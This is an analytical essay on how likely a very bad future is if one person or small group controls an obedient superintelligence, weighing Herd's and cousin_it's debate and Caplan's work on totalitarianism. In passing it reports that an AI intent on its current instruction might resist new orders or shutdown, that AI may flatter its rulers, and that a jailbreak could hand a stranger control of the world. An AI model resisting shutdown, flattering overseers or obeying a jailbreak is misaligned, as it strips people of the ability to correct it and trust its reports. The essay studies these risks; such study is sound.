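# Human control of a single superintelligence: estimates of very bad outcomes and the risks of the transition

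## What the estimates are estimates of

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters for power, including science, engineering, persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built one. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes systems that would work hundreds of times faster than people, take in vastly more data, and form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. He writes that such systems could replace companies, nations or civilisation itself.

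Writers disagree about how likely the future is to be very bad if a single superintelligence gains decisive power over the world and obeys one person or a small group. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) is a published debate between two nearly opposite views. Seth Herd expects secure power to make most people better and thinks the risk is low, while his pseudonymous opponent expects rulers who answer to nobody to treat everyone else badly. Other writers argue that a human takeover could turn out worse than a takeover by the AI itself. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people are estimating the probabilities of different events.

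### One decision-maker at the top

The standard word for power of this kind is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published in a philosophy journal in 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach.

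Bostrom argues that a singleton can be good, bad or neutral. A good one could solve problems, especially arms races, that rival powers may be unable to solve among themselves. The danger is that a bad one would lack the outside correction that states face today. When a state goes bad now, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run societies elsewhere. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might remain stable forever, which is why people discuss the scenario in terms of the entire future rather than one ruler's lifetime.

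The singleton considered here consists of a superintelligence and a controller, the person or small group whose instructions the superintelligence follows. The controller sets the aims, and the power to achieve them comes from the AI.

### Obedience and good values

Researchers use "alignment" for the effort to make AI systems pursue the right aims, but they disagree about whose aims those are. Herd's *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* distinguishes value alignment from intent alignment. A value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own, whoever gives the orders, while an intent-aligned AI does whatever its controller wants.

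Writers also use the narrower term, "intent alignment", in different ways. Some stretch it to cover anything that humans might want for any reason, which makes value alignment a special case of it. In a discussion titled *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd told a critic that he means short-term personal intent, that is, following instructions as the person who gave them meant them. A commenter on Herd's own essay thought the distinction between intent and value alignment was too sharp. The commenter argued that as an obedient AI gets better at common sense and at grasping what people mean, it comes closer to serving their deep, long-term values. That may well be right, and it bears on what a ruler would do after long reflection, but the AI would still be serving only the controller's deep values.

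Herd thinks value alignment is the better goal but probably the harder one to achieve. Developers can build a system that follows instructions without defining human values, and if they get something slightly wrong, they can tell it to explain itself or shut down. The people who run AI projects also have a personal reason to choose obedience, since everyone prefers their own values to an average of humanity's. Herd offers no data for this forecast about incentives, but he concedes that obedience "leaves fallible, selfish humans in charge."

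An AI's perfect obedience does not by itself prevent a very bad outcome. The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, published on the blog Windows On Theory, treats intelligence and obedience as independent qualities. A system might be clever enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis or work out fusion power and still have no aim except to follow its instructions in letter and spirit. Solving the technical problem in this sense does not require an AI that loves humanity or is incapable of doing harm when ordered to. Two people could control identical systems, and one might order a cure for every disease and then a transfer of power to an elected assembly, while the other orders the system to find and punish everybody who ever laughed at him. If both get exactly what they asked for, intent alignment has succeeded in both cases.

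Such obedience also removes a safeguard that human institutions have always had, which is that orders to an army or a spy agency pass through people who may refuse or leak. The same essay gives Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet nuclear forces officer during the Cold War, and Edward Snowden as examples of the disobedience that a government would be unlikely to build into its machines. *Alignment to Evil* builds on this point to argue that an organisation able to make a superintelligence achieve any goal also chooses the goal, so a good result depends on whether the organisation is committed to the common good.

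### Four events behind one number

People who work on AI often share estimates of "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Such an estimate can cover at least four separate events.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His estimate covers singletons of every type, including a democratic world republic, arising at any date, so it is not a forecast of dictatorship.

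*Humans control it.* In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes a group of humans who use AI to seize power for themselves from AI systems that seize power and disempower humanity. He calls humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation "disenfranchisement", and he counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. So if humans controlled a single superintelligence, humanity would keep its influence over the future even though nearly every individual would lose theirs. The value of human control also depends on who has it, and Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different matter from the loss of democratic control.

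*The transition ends in catastrophe.* The transition runs from the first AI able to confer decisive power until control of the world is secure and uncontested. During this time, rivals still have the means to fight and a reason to do it soon. Bostrom warned of the harm and risks when one nation tries to create a singleton by force while its opponents retain significant powers. The catastrophe might be a war, human extinction, or the discovery that the AI was less obedient than its makers believed.

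*The settled period is very bad.* This period begins once no rival can threaten the controller. Whatever happens from then on reflects what the controller wants and what he has failed to understand or not bothered to ask.

Herd and cousin_it disagreed about the boundary between the two periods. In the comments under their debate, Herd suggested that he was describing a world after scarcity had ended, while cousin_it was describing a transitional one. cousin_it replied that the world after scarcity may never come, because competition can consume any amount of resources and whoever declines to spend them gets taken over. He allowed that it might come in a world with one powerful and benevolent agent. If cousin_it is right, much of what Herd calls "transition" could go on indefinitely, at least where several powers survive.

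A single p(doom) combines these events. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on one challenge, AI alignment. Anyone who holds that view and means intent alignment by it in effect assumes that human controllers pose no risk. By contrast, *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* claims that existential risk is far higher given intent-aligned AI than given AI that serves values a society has chosen democratically. The post compares two conditional probabilities, so it keeps the two cases separate. Herd notes that researchers who work on near-term systems mostly think of alignment as obedience and give much lower figures for p(doom) than those who worry about superintelligence in the long run, who mostly think of it as value alignment.

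Two people can give the same probability of a very bad outcome for entirely different reasons. One might expect AI to escape human control but trust almost any human who kept control of it, while the other expects AI to obey and fears what the people giving it orders will do. A breakthrough in making AI follow instructions would greatly reassure the first person but might horrify the second.

### How bad is bad

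"Doom" also doesn't specify how bad an outcome has to be. The most careful scale available is in *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). Its zero point is near-term extinction, and its top is a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "near-best" future achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50%.

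The percentages are defined by gambles. The near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of the near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the other. Likewise, a future is worth a tenth of the best if a guarantee of it is as good as a 10% chance of the best, with extinction otherwise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are mainly interested in how much of the best future humanity might miss. A question about dictators needs the region below zero as well, so the scale has to extend downwards:

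| Outcome | Place on the scale | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Worse than no conscious life, or vast and permanent suffering | A ruler keeps enormous populations in torment |
| Mediocre | Above zero, but under half the value of the best feasible future | People live tolerably and most of what was possible never happens |
| Good | From half to nine tenths | A flourishing civilisation with one serious and lasting flaw |
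| Near-best | Nine tenths or more | Nearly everything of value that could exist does |

The definition of "very bad" has two parts because a future could contain enough happiness to come out above zero overall and still include suffering on an astronomical scale. Researchers call this danger s-risk. Such a future counts as very bad here despite its positive total.

Suppose a controller is fond of Earth and has no ambitions beyond it. He orders the superintelligence to end poverty, disease and war. Then he forbids any further change, including settling other planets, creating new kinds of mind and reforming the customs he grew up with. Ten billion people live in comfort, generation after generation, and the rest of the universe stays unused.

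Someone who counts only very bad outcomes would not count the frozen Earth. Most of its inhabitants might approve of their lives, and they are far better off than people today. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a civilisation flourishing across a whole galaxy might hold billions of times the value of one that never left the solar system. If so, the frozen Earth is close enough to zero value to count, like extinction, as what they call an existential catastrophe, a future of near-zero value. Anyone who takes this view literally should exchange a guaranteed comfortable Earth for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. Many readers will refuse, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say that their view does not seem intuitively obvious once they have defined value through gambles.

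The verdict also depends on the total view, a contested position in moral philosophy that adds up everyone's wellbeing. On that view, a small, happy population misses out on almost all value. Views that give weight to average wellbeing can favour the small population. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be one that leaves most of the cosmos alone as a nature preserve, and by that standard the controller got the largest decision right.

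Arguments about AI regularly stall over the difference between losing most possible value and ending up with a very bad outcome. In the comments on *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*, one person called a superintelligence aligned to normal human values a big win, and another replied that such a future hardly counts beside utopia. Both could have been right about what would happen. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* corrected the second view, pointing out that a world worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible future need not be barren, and that its joy and freedom would be real. A high probability that human rulers would lose most possible value is therefore compatible with a low probability of a very bad outcome, and both estimates may come from the same picture of the future.

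### Putting the risks together

With the events and the scale kept apart, the risk takes a simple form:

total risk = T + (1 − T) × S

T is the chance that the transition ends in catastrophe, so the factor (1 − T) is the chance that the world reaches the settled period. S is the chance that the settled period is very bad, given that the world reaches it. Both T and S assume that one person or a small group is on course to control an obedient superintelligence. Calculating a full p(doom) would also require the probability of that scenario and the risk from every other route, including AI takeover.

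The outcomes counted in the two terms can differ in severity. Extinction during the transition counts toward T, but it scores zero on the scale, not below zero. Anyone who cares only about outcomes worse than an empty universe should include in T only the transitions that lead to such outcomes, and will get a smaller total.

S depends on who the controller turns out to be, so it breaks down further:

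S = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Each p is the chance that a given kind of controller emerges from the transition, and the p's add up to one. Each s is the chance of a very bad settled period under that kind of controller. The kinds might include a sadist, an indifferent person, a believer in a rigid creed, a person of ordinary goodwill, and a committee whose members restrain one another. Herd's figure of 1–10% is for S alone, and he allows separately for a rough transition. Moving the threshold changes every s. If it is "mediocre or worse" instead of "very bad", the ruler of the frozen Earth goes from adding nothing to S to adding his full share.

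T and S are connected through the p's. A long and violent struggle may favour ruthless contenders, in which case worlds that survive a dangerous transition will have worse rulers on average than worlds that had an easy one. The formula still holds, because S refers only to worlds that reach the settled period, but anyone who estimates S by assuming that an ordinary person is in control is also assuming something about how that person gained control.

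## The case that secure power makes rulers better

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), an essay that grew out of his debate with cousin_it, Herd argues that secure power makes most people better. "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. Herd doesn't regard rule by one person as safe, and he would prefer that nobody build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability across most fields, until researchers have better plans. He defends concentrated power as possibly the least bad practical option because he expects wide access to such systems to be more dangerous. His claim that secure power improves people doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is the main reason his estimate of S, the chance of a very bad settled period, is so low.

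### From an obedient AI to a single ruler

The argument starts with a forecast that developers are more likely to build AGI that follows instructions than value-aligned AGI. Herd first made it in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) and gave fuller reasons in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). Companies already train their models to follow instructions, and they would probably not release a model that often ignored its users. They could also order an obedient AGI to be honest and to help with its own alignment. By the second essay, Herd was more confident that developers would try this approach but less confident that it would be easy.

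One serious difficulty is that companies also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and those aims might override obedience at a critical moment. Another is that an AI whose strongest aim is to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a new one, since the old task would then go unfinished. To prevent this, Herd proposes a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, then stay open to future instructions, and only then carry out the current one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. A third difficulty is jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. A stranger with a good enough jailbreak could order the system to take over the world and put him in charge.

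Every later step of the argument depends on the AI being loyal. If it only appears loyal, the ruler has neither the security nor the honest advice that Herd expects to improve him.

Herd doesn't expect several AGIs of similar strength to coexist for long. He thinks the leaders of the race would use their own AGI's advice to sabotage other projects. The only exception he finds fairly plausible is that the United States and China advance side by side, each deterred from sabotage by the other's nuclear weapons. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he argued that AGI capable of improving itself would spread unless somebody acted decisively to stop it. He now concludes that one person or a small group is fairly likely to end up with control.

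He writes about a single ruler for simplicity, but he thinks a small cooperative group would be safer. If the AI gave its controllers no way to benefit from fighting one another, it could roughly average their wishes, which would remove most of the risk that one horrible person's values determine the future.

### Why security might improve a ruler

Herd calls a person "basically good" if they wish other people well more than they wish them harm. He thinks the vast majority of people meet this standard, including most of those psychologists classify as sociopaths. He also thinks powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average, "enough to worry about but not despair over". He treats the desire to dominate as a partly separate trait, so a person could be basically good and still enjoy giving orders.

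Many rulers who were not sadists have done terrible things, and Herd blames this mostly on their circumstances. He argues that no ruler has ever been secure. A monarch who lost power could expect death or torture for himself and his family. Rulers also needed their subjects' labour, competed with one another for land and wealth, and took advice from people with strong reasons to flatter them. Herd attributes most of the suffering under dictatorships to greed, ignorance and incompetence. He says the psychological literature supports his view only indirectly, and that everything he knows about late Russian serfdom, his main historical example, comes from asking AI models.

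A loyal superintelligence would remove these pressures, because nobody could overthrow the ruler and he would need nobody's labour. Probably the strongest step in the argument is that he could also be generous while giving up almost nothing. A Russian noble who freed his serfs would have impoverished himself, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence could make all his subjects richer than kings with one instruction. He wouldn't need to be unusually generous to do this. Herd points out that the average person gives little to strangers but rarely gives nothing at all, and even a tiny share of enormous resources could give everyone on Earth a very good life.

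Herd also argues that the superintelligence would be an honest adviser. He concedes that current AI systems are highly sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear, and he expects this to continue for some time. But he argues that a system capable of superhuman strategy and invention has to be very good at distinguishing truth from imagination, so it would flatter the ruler only if he asked it to. The ruler would remember asking, so this kind of self-deception would be harder to sustain than the ordinary kind, which people usually don't notice. The ruler's critics would call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and Herd thinks the ruler would almost certainly ask the AI whether they had a point.

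Herd isn't consistent about this step. In the main text, he writes that the sort of person who would seize control is unlikely to blind himself deliberately. In a footnote, he writes that people tend to avoid those who raise emotionally difficult questions, and that the same tendency will lead rulers to tell their AI to be sycophantic. If the footnote is right, many rulers would tell their AI early on to stop giving honest advice.

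Finally, Herd expects the long-term future to reflect what a ruler comes to value after decades or centuries of thinking in security, rather than the values he held on his first day. He sees little reason for a secure ruler to bind himself to those first values, because that would mean giving up freedom. He guesses that most people would eventually settle on something like "libertarian utilitarianism", meaning they would leave others free and promote others' wellbeing while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. The ruler might still make his subjects celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour for a thousand years, but Herd thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

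He says that secure power "probably purifies", meaning that a ruler's beliefs and values would become more coherent. A sadist who thought carefully for a century might only become a more consistent sadist, so this is good only if the ruler's beliefs and values were good on balance to begin with.

### Two figures and three events

If one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence and holds it for as long as he wants, Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99% and the risk of very bad outcomes at 1–10%. He says his uncertainty is large but "relatively well-calibrated", because he has looked for better evidence or arguments in either direction and found none. Calibration normally means that events to which someone assigns a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and there is no record of superintelligent dictatorships to check his estimates against. The figures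 are one thoughtful person's guesses, and Herd writes that the matter is far too uncertain to bet the future on.

The 1–10% figure also does two jobs. In the essay's summary it is the chance of a very bad outcome. Further on, Herd appears to use it for the chance that a truly horrible person, far out on the scale of sadism or lack of empathy, gains absolute power. The relation between these two events is:

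P(very bad) = P(horrible ruler) × P(very bad, given a horrible ruler) + P(other ruler) × P(very bad, given another ruler)

The probability of a horrible ruler equals the probability of a very bad outcome if horrible rulers always produce very bad outcomes and other rulers never do. Suppose instead that 5% of likely rulers are horrible and all of them produce very bad outcomes, while one in ten of the others does so through a moral error or a strange wish. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, which is above Herd's range. If only one in fifty of the others does so, the total is 6.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on how often the other rulers produce very bad outcomes, and Herd gives no separate figure for that.

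In a comment under *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd writes that people who are simply sadistic toward most sentient beings make up less than 1% of humanity, perhaps much less, but that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. The struggle for control would have to raise the share of sadistic people more than tenfold for it to reach 10%. The range is therefore wide largely because of doubt about how strongly that struggle favours the worst contenders.

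These estimates leave at most nine percentage points for mediocre outcomes, and only if 90% of outcomes are good and 1% are very bad. If the split is 99% and 1%, or 90% and 10%, nothing is left. Herd considers the odds of a stable mediocre future "pretty low", but he calls his reasoning on this point "awfully weak". It consists of asking readers to picture a universe full of suburbs, or an Earth kept in conservative stasis while the rest of the universe stays empty, and to consider how likely it is that someone would choose this and never change his mind.

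Herd's definition of "good" partly explains why he leaves so little room for mediocre outcomes. He counts an outcome as good if the people living in it and many of the most thoughtful people alive today would highly approve of it overall. His "fairly good" outcomes include a future in which traditional values never change but everyone is happy. If that civilisation also stayed on one planet, it would closely resemble the frozen Earth, which ranks near zero on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. A reader could accept all of Herd's predictions about human behaviour and still classify a large part of his 90–99% as mediocre.

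### The risks on Herd's own list

Herd's list of the main ways human control could go wrong starts with a horrible ruler. He accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and that no amount of safety, joy or information would improve some of them. In a discussion under the debate, he agreed with a commenter that good people might decline to take over even when they could do so without bloodshed. But he thinks they would put their scruples aside once their AGI told them that holding back would probably lead to a permanent dystopia or to everyone's death. An ambitious and much less decent contender could use the same argument. Herd also observes that people often gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative, so viciousness isn't always an advantage. Because the outcome would depend on the individual in charge, he thinks it makes sense to put a lot of effort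 into the 2028 American presidential election.

The next danger is that a basically good ruler makes an enormous moral mistake and never corrects it. Herd's example is a ruler who doesn't recognise that sentient AIs matter morally. He notes that this ruler, unlike slave owners and factory farmers, would gain nothing material from the error and so would have less reason to defend it. That seems doubtful. If the systems that ran the economy were sentient, or the superintelligence itself was, admitting it might oblige the ruler to free the systems his power depended on. A kind ruler could preside over the suffering of billions of digital minds without knowing it, which would be a very bad outcome even if every human lived well.

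A ruler could also be fairly decent and still want something that most people would find bizarre or terrible. Herd imagines a universe of brutal competition between unenhanced humans, or a universe kept empty so that one man can be alone. The ruler might refuse all new information, or hear it and not care. The universe of competition could be worse than no conscious life at all, depending on how much suffering it involved, and the empty universe would be about as bad as extinction.

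Some rulers would want adulation or an active part in everyone's affairs. Herd thinks that favouring or suppressing particular people, projects and cultural movements might be a minor flaw in an otherwise ideal world. He considers erasing whole cultures and their history bad, but better than extinction. He thinks mind control for the sake of admiration is so plainly evil that a ruler would need an unusual self-image to order it, and that admiration loses much of its appeal when it is forced.

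One commenter under the debate thought that this desire for approval undermined the whole theory. Many people today are almost entirely safe from physical harm and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control his subjects' opinions to keep their approval. Herd called this a good point that he had addressed only a little. He replied that social worries are much less stressful than the prospect of torture, and that they might even help, because giving people what they want is the most straightforward way to be popular. But he added that a superintelligence could engineer universal admiration for the ruler and that this "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". In his essay, he had treated the same act as a mark of an unusual and probably evil person. If a critic of tyranny can come to tolerate it within one comment, a ruler who badly wants to be loved might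 do so too.

The last item on the list is that the ruler prevents ethical, psychological and cultural progress. Herd considers this more serious but doubts that it would be fully permanent, since the ruler might relent "if only out of boredom or curiosity". But elsewhere in the essay he argues that past rulers became bored and cranky because they lacked unlimited power over their experiences and their own minds, which this ruler would have. A ruler who can remove his own boredom may never be moved by it to allow progress again.

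The horrible ruler is the only one of these dangers with a numerical estimate. The others lead to outcomes ranging from an irritating world to a very bad one, including mediocre outcomes that the two ranges nearly exclude.

### Objections to the premises

A commenter on the essay called its evidence "wishful thinking" and compared the argument to the claim that real dictatorship has never been tried. The commenter argued that Herd had found motives other than sadism for historical cruelty and had treated them as excuses. On this view, most evil people hurt others for a little profit or pleasure, not at great personal sacrifice, and don't care that the victim loses far more than they gain.

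Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to someone whose superintelligence could outproduce everybody else by as much as he liked. He also said that most powerful people are fairly normal and have more empathy than sadism, which he thinks is enough for a good future on average. His answer is stronger on profit than on pleasure, because abundance doesn't remove every pleasure that depends on another person's submission. When someone raised sexual motives under the debate, Herd replied that a ruler who wasn't highly sadistic would rather have partners who liked and respected him. That is plausible for many people, but he is guessing what they would prefer when nobody could refuse them.

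In another exchange, a commenter predicted that a ruler who thinks he is good would abolish torture and replace it with "incentives" for bad people to reform. If the incentives made their lives hell, he could call that their own free choice and ask his superintelligence to word the policy so that he felt better about it. Herd suggested that the incentives could be greater enjoyment for better behaviour, then said he wasn't sure anyone should design pressures to change people at all. He also conceded that a bad ruler's AI would probably give the ruler the same answer. So an AI that never lies could still keep giving a ruler respectable reasons to do what he already wanted.

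The most thorough criticism came from a commenter who doubted that comfort leads to moral growth, because people often improve when hardship or discontent forces them to, and they tend to try distractions like entertainment and shopping first. A superintelligence could provide better distractions than anyone has had before. The commenter asked readers to imagine a three-year-old ruler who gets whatever he asks for, and who neither faces a challenge nor matures unless he asks to. Few people would expect him to grow into the best version of himself, and the commenter saw no guarantee that an adult in the same position would do much better.

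This commenter took Herd to assume that the ruler has a small, constant chance ε each day of asking for help to become wiser. Given enough centuries, he would almost certainly ask, but he might first make another request that changes his mind and leaves him uninterested in asking. If the daily chance of that is δ, and both chances are small, the probability that he asks for that help first is about ε/(ε + δ), even if he lives forever. The commenter added that an AI could truthfully tell the ruler that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology, so honest advice alone wouldn't lead him to libertarian utilitarianism.

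Herd agreed that moral progress isn't guaranteed and said he had tried to convey the same uncertainty. He then wrote, "I don't expect anyone to change their values," which is hard to reconcile with the essay. There he expects rulers to refine their beliefs "and therefore their values" and makes that process central to the long-term outcome. In his reply he relies on a simpler argument that doesn't require the ruler to become wiser or more consistent. A ruler who cares about other people's wellbeing even slightly more than he wants them to suffer only has to tell the superintelligence to make their lives better, in as much or as little detail as he likes.

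The simpler argument is easier to defend because it assumes only that the ruler has a little goodwill, that being generous would take little sacrifice, and that the AI understands what people mean. It gives a real reason to think that most rulers wouldn't deliberately create a very bad future, but much less reason to expect a near-best one. A ruler who gave that order once, out of mild kindness, and then lost interest might leave everybody comfortable on a single planet for as long as his power lasted. He could also leave the AIs out of the order because it never occurred to him that they might matter morally.

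## The case that unaccountable rule would probably end badly

In his simplest argument, Herd assumes only that a ruler slightly wishes other people well and gives the superintelligence one instruction. In his statement for their debate, cousin_it doubts that powerless people can count on even that. He grants that an "overlord" with an AI and completely powerless subjects would be historically new, but not entirely, because large imbalances of power have existed before. He writes that subjects usually had it worse when power was more absolute and less accountable.

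cousin_it's best evidence is King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians but horrible to the Congolese. The same man ruled both, so his character can't explain the difference. cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on the size of the power gap and little on other details of the ruler's situation. He imagines the same pattern in an office, where a department head bullies the junior clerk more than the senior one.

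The comparison holds the ruler constant, but other differences could each account for part of the difference in treatment. Leopold profited from Congolese labour, ruled the Congo from another continent, and lived in a Europe where many people thought Africans inferior. A ruler with a superintelligence would have no economic reason to exploit anyone, and cousin_it anticipates this point with the example of the early United States, which didn't need the labour of Native Americans and treated them terribly anyway. Settlers wanted their land, so not being needed for labour didn't protect them.

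Next he supposes an overlord with enough territory and wealth to easily spare some for his favourite creatures. Those creatures need not be us. The overlord could create new ones that he liked better, or keep some humans and discard the rest, and nobody would have any recourse.

cousin_it never gives a probability. He says that AI in many hands has "a much better chance of a good future" than AI in a few, and in the comments he calls the danger from overlords much more certain than the danger from somebody with a doomsday machine in a basement. Those are comparisons, and they don't yield a value for S, the chance of a very bad settled period.

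The futures he describes also vary greatly in how bad they are. A worldwide Congo would be very bad by any definition. If the ruler merely left his subjects poor, their lives might still be worth living, and the outcome would then be mediocre. If the ruler replaced humanity with creatures that flourished, it would be a catastrophe for the people he discarded, but someone who simply adds up wellbeing might rank the result as good. So a reader could agree that unaccountable rule would probably end badly for people alive today and still give a fairly low probability to very bad outcomes.

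### What rulers needed from the ruled

The structural argument behind these examples doesn't depend on Leopold. Rulers have had selfish reasons to keep their subjects alive and tolerably content. They needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight in the army, and those people could strike, hide the harvest, flee or desert. Herd accepts this much, attributing past balances of power to rulers' dependence on the governed and to tight limits on what would-be oppressors could know and do.

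A superintelligence would remove that dependence. If machines do the work, a strike does not hurt the ruler, and he does not need taxes when his factories already make whatever he wants. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that autonomous weapons may put entire armies under one person's control and that surveillance could make resistance impossible to organise. One commenter in an online discussion of whom to trust with such systems observed that people in even the worst societies today could in theory rise up together. Sufficiently advanced AI might remove that possibility, whoever controlled the AI.

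The argument comes down to a simple sum:

what subjects receive = what the ruler gives because he needs them + what he gives because he wants them to live well

Bad rulers have still had to pay the first amount. When it falls to zero, only the ruler's preferences protect anyone.

But needing people has also been a reason to enslave them. A plantation owner who could have grown his crop without workers would have had no motive to buy slaves. A ruler who doesn't need labour therefore has one less reason to be cruel, as well as one less reason for restraint. If he is indifferent to people, he has no reason to exploit them and no reason to feed them. They might live undisturbed on land he doesn't want, or starve because he wants all of it.

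The ruler may still need labour, but from AI systems instead of people. The ruler would rely on these systems for everything, and they couldn't strike because developers would have built them to obey. If they can suffer, they would be in the position of the Congolese. 80,000 Hours describes this as a kind of digital totalitarianism, in which an oppressive state denies AI systems suitable protections and uses them in ways that cause suffering.

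Herd's reply is that generosity would require almost no sacrifice. If the world's output grows a thousandfold and the ruler gives away 1% of it, the recipients share ten times what the whole world produces today. Under the debate, Herd wrote that he would agree with cousin_it about leaders taking the lion's share and leaving scraps if he did not expect this abundance, but that with it the scraps become "arbitrarily huge".

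Earlier in the same exchange, cousin_it argued that if people were good enough by nature, there wouldn't be so much easily preventable homelessness now. He treats history as an upper limit on how good people are, and he thinks that limit is quite low. Homelessness does show that people leave some easily preventable harm in place. But no single person decides whether it continues, and voters disagree about the method and about who should pay. Someone who controlled a superintelligence could end homelessness with one instruction and would hardly notice the cost, so the limit is probably higher than cousin_it thinks.

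The superintelligence would also make everything the ruler might want easier to achieve, including cruelty. Tormenting a population used to take guards, informers and camps. Any of these could fail, and the guards and informers could refuse. Now the ruler would only have to give an order. Herd's reply works well for a ruler with slight goodwill, because even 1% of an enormous economy is a fortune. It works badly for a ruler with none, who could give people nothing. It works only partly for a ruler who would rather fill the universe with something other than people, because anything he gave to humans would leave less for what he prefers.

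### Rulers who want to improve people

A ruler who means well can also be dangerous. cousin_it imagines a lucky case where the overlord wants to do good to everybody. If his idea of good comes from a religion or an ideology, nothing stops him from imposing it. He could put gay people through conversion therapy or try to create a New Soviet Man, the selfless citizen that Soviet communists hoped to produce.

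The economist Bryan Caplan draws on history to support this worry in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed over 100 million civilians, though they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. He argues that the brutality was mainly meant to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. People don't want to change that much, so the state had to threaten them with harsh punishment, and the main way to make the threats credible was to carry them out on a massive scale. Some people resisted anyway, and others couldn't comply at all, such as aristocrats who couldn't change their class origins or Jews who couldn't become Aryans. The regimes dealt with both groups through special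 prisons or mass murder.

Herd blames most historical cruelty on practical pressures, such as fear of overthrow and the need for labour, and he expects it to fade when those pressures go. But if Caplan is right, the main cause of the last century's largest political killings was the rulers' creeds. Security wouldn't remove a ruler's creed, and it would give the ruler more freedom to pursue it.

One answer is that terror was a practical tool, and a superintelligence would offer gentler ones. It might persuade people or alter them painlessly, where Stalin could only frighten them. That would probably save many lives, but it wouldn't help people whom the creed condemns for their birth. It would also leave a population remade to suit one man. How bad that is depends on what the remade people feel and how much we think it matters that they had no choice.

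Caplan's "small fraction" is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Nobody can rerun the Soviet Union with fewer purges to see whether Stalin would have survived, and Stalin may have believed that he needed them. Caplan is writing about totalitarian states, an extreme type. 80,000 Hours cites the research institute V-Dem as classifying about half of the world's countries as autocratic, but totalitarian regimes differ from other autocracies in demanding the complete subservience of the whole population. His account is evidence that a controller with a rigid creed would be dangerous, but not of how likely such a person is to end up in control, and S depends on both the danger and the likelihood.

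cousin_it doubts that the AI could talk such a ruler out of it, because he thinks the ruler would never accept an AI that second-guessed him. He writes that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and his current example is the United States government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not let its models restrict what the government does. He expects a flattered ruler to gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

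The example supports only part of this. A government that wants an AI to refuse nothing may still want accurate reports from it, since false reports can lose wars. The dispute suggests that governments will try to remove the AI's ability to refuse orders. If they succeed, a ruler could hear every objection to his plan, stated honestly and in full, and still carry it out.

### Why past totalitarian states didn't last

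Bad rulers have at least been temporary. In draft excerpts from his chapter, which he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell to its enemies in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

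Caplan then asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or an accident. If it was inherent, totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk, but if future rulers could learn to avoid their predecessors' fate, it is one of the most important risks to prevent.

Caplan's own answer centres on succession, because a regime lasts only if each new leader still wants to continue it. Rival societies make this difficult even when they never invade. A totalitarian state that shuts out the rest of the world falls dangerously behind, so it has to expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their faith in the system. A world government would end that dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its leaders would have no foreign example to admire. Caplan therefore concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government and the great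 technological danger is anything that helps solve succession.

80,000 Hours extends this to AI. Putting its account together with Caplan's gives four limits on totalitarian rule, each with something that might remove it:

| Limit | How it worked in the past | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rivals | Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge lost wars | A lead in AI that gives one state overwhelming military superiority |
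| Resistance at home | Rival groups or popular movements undermined the leaders | Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons |
| Succession | New leaders relaxed the system or let it collapse | A much longer life for the ruler, or an AI that pursues his aims after his death |
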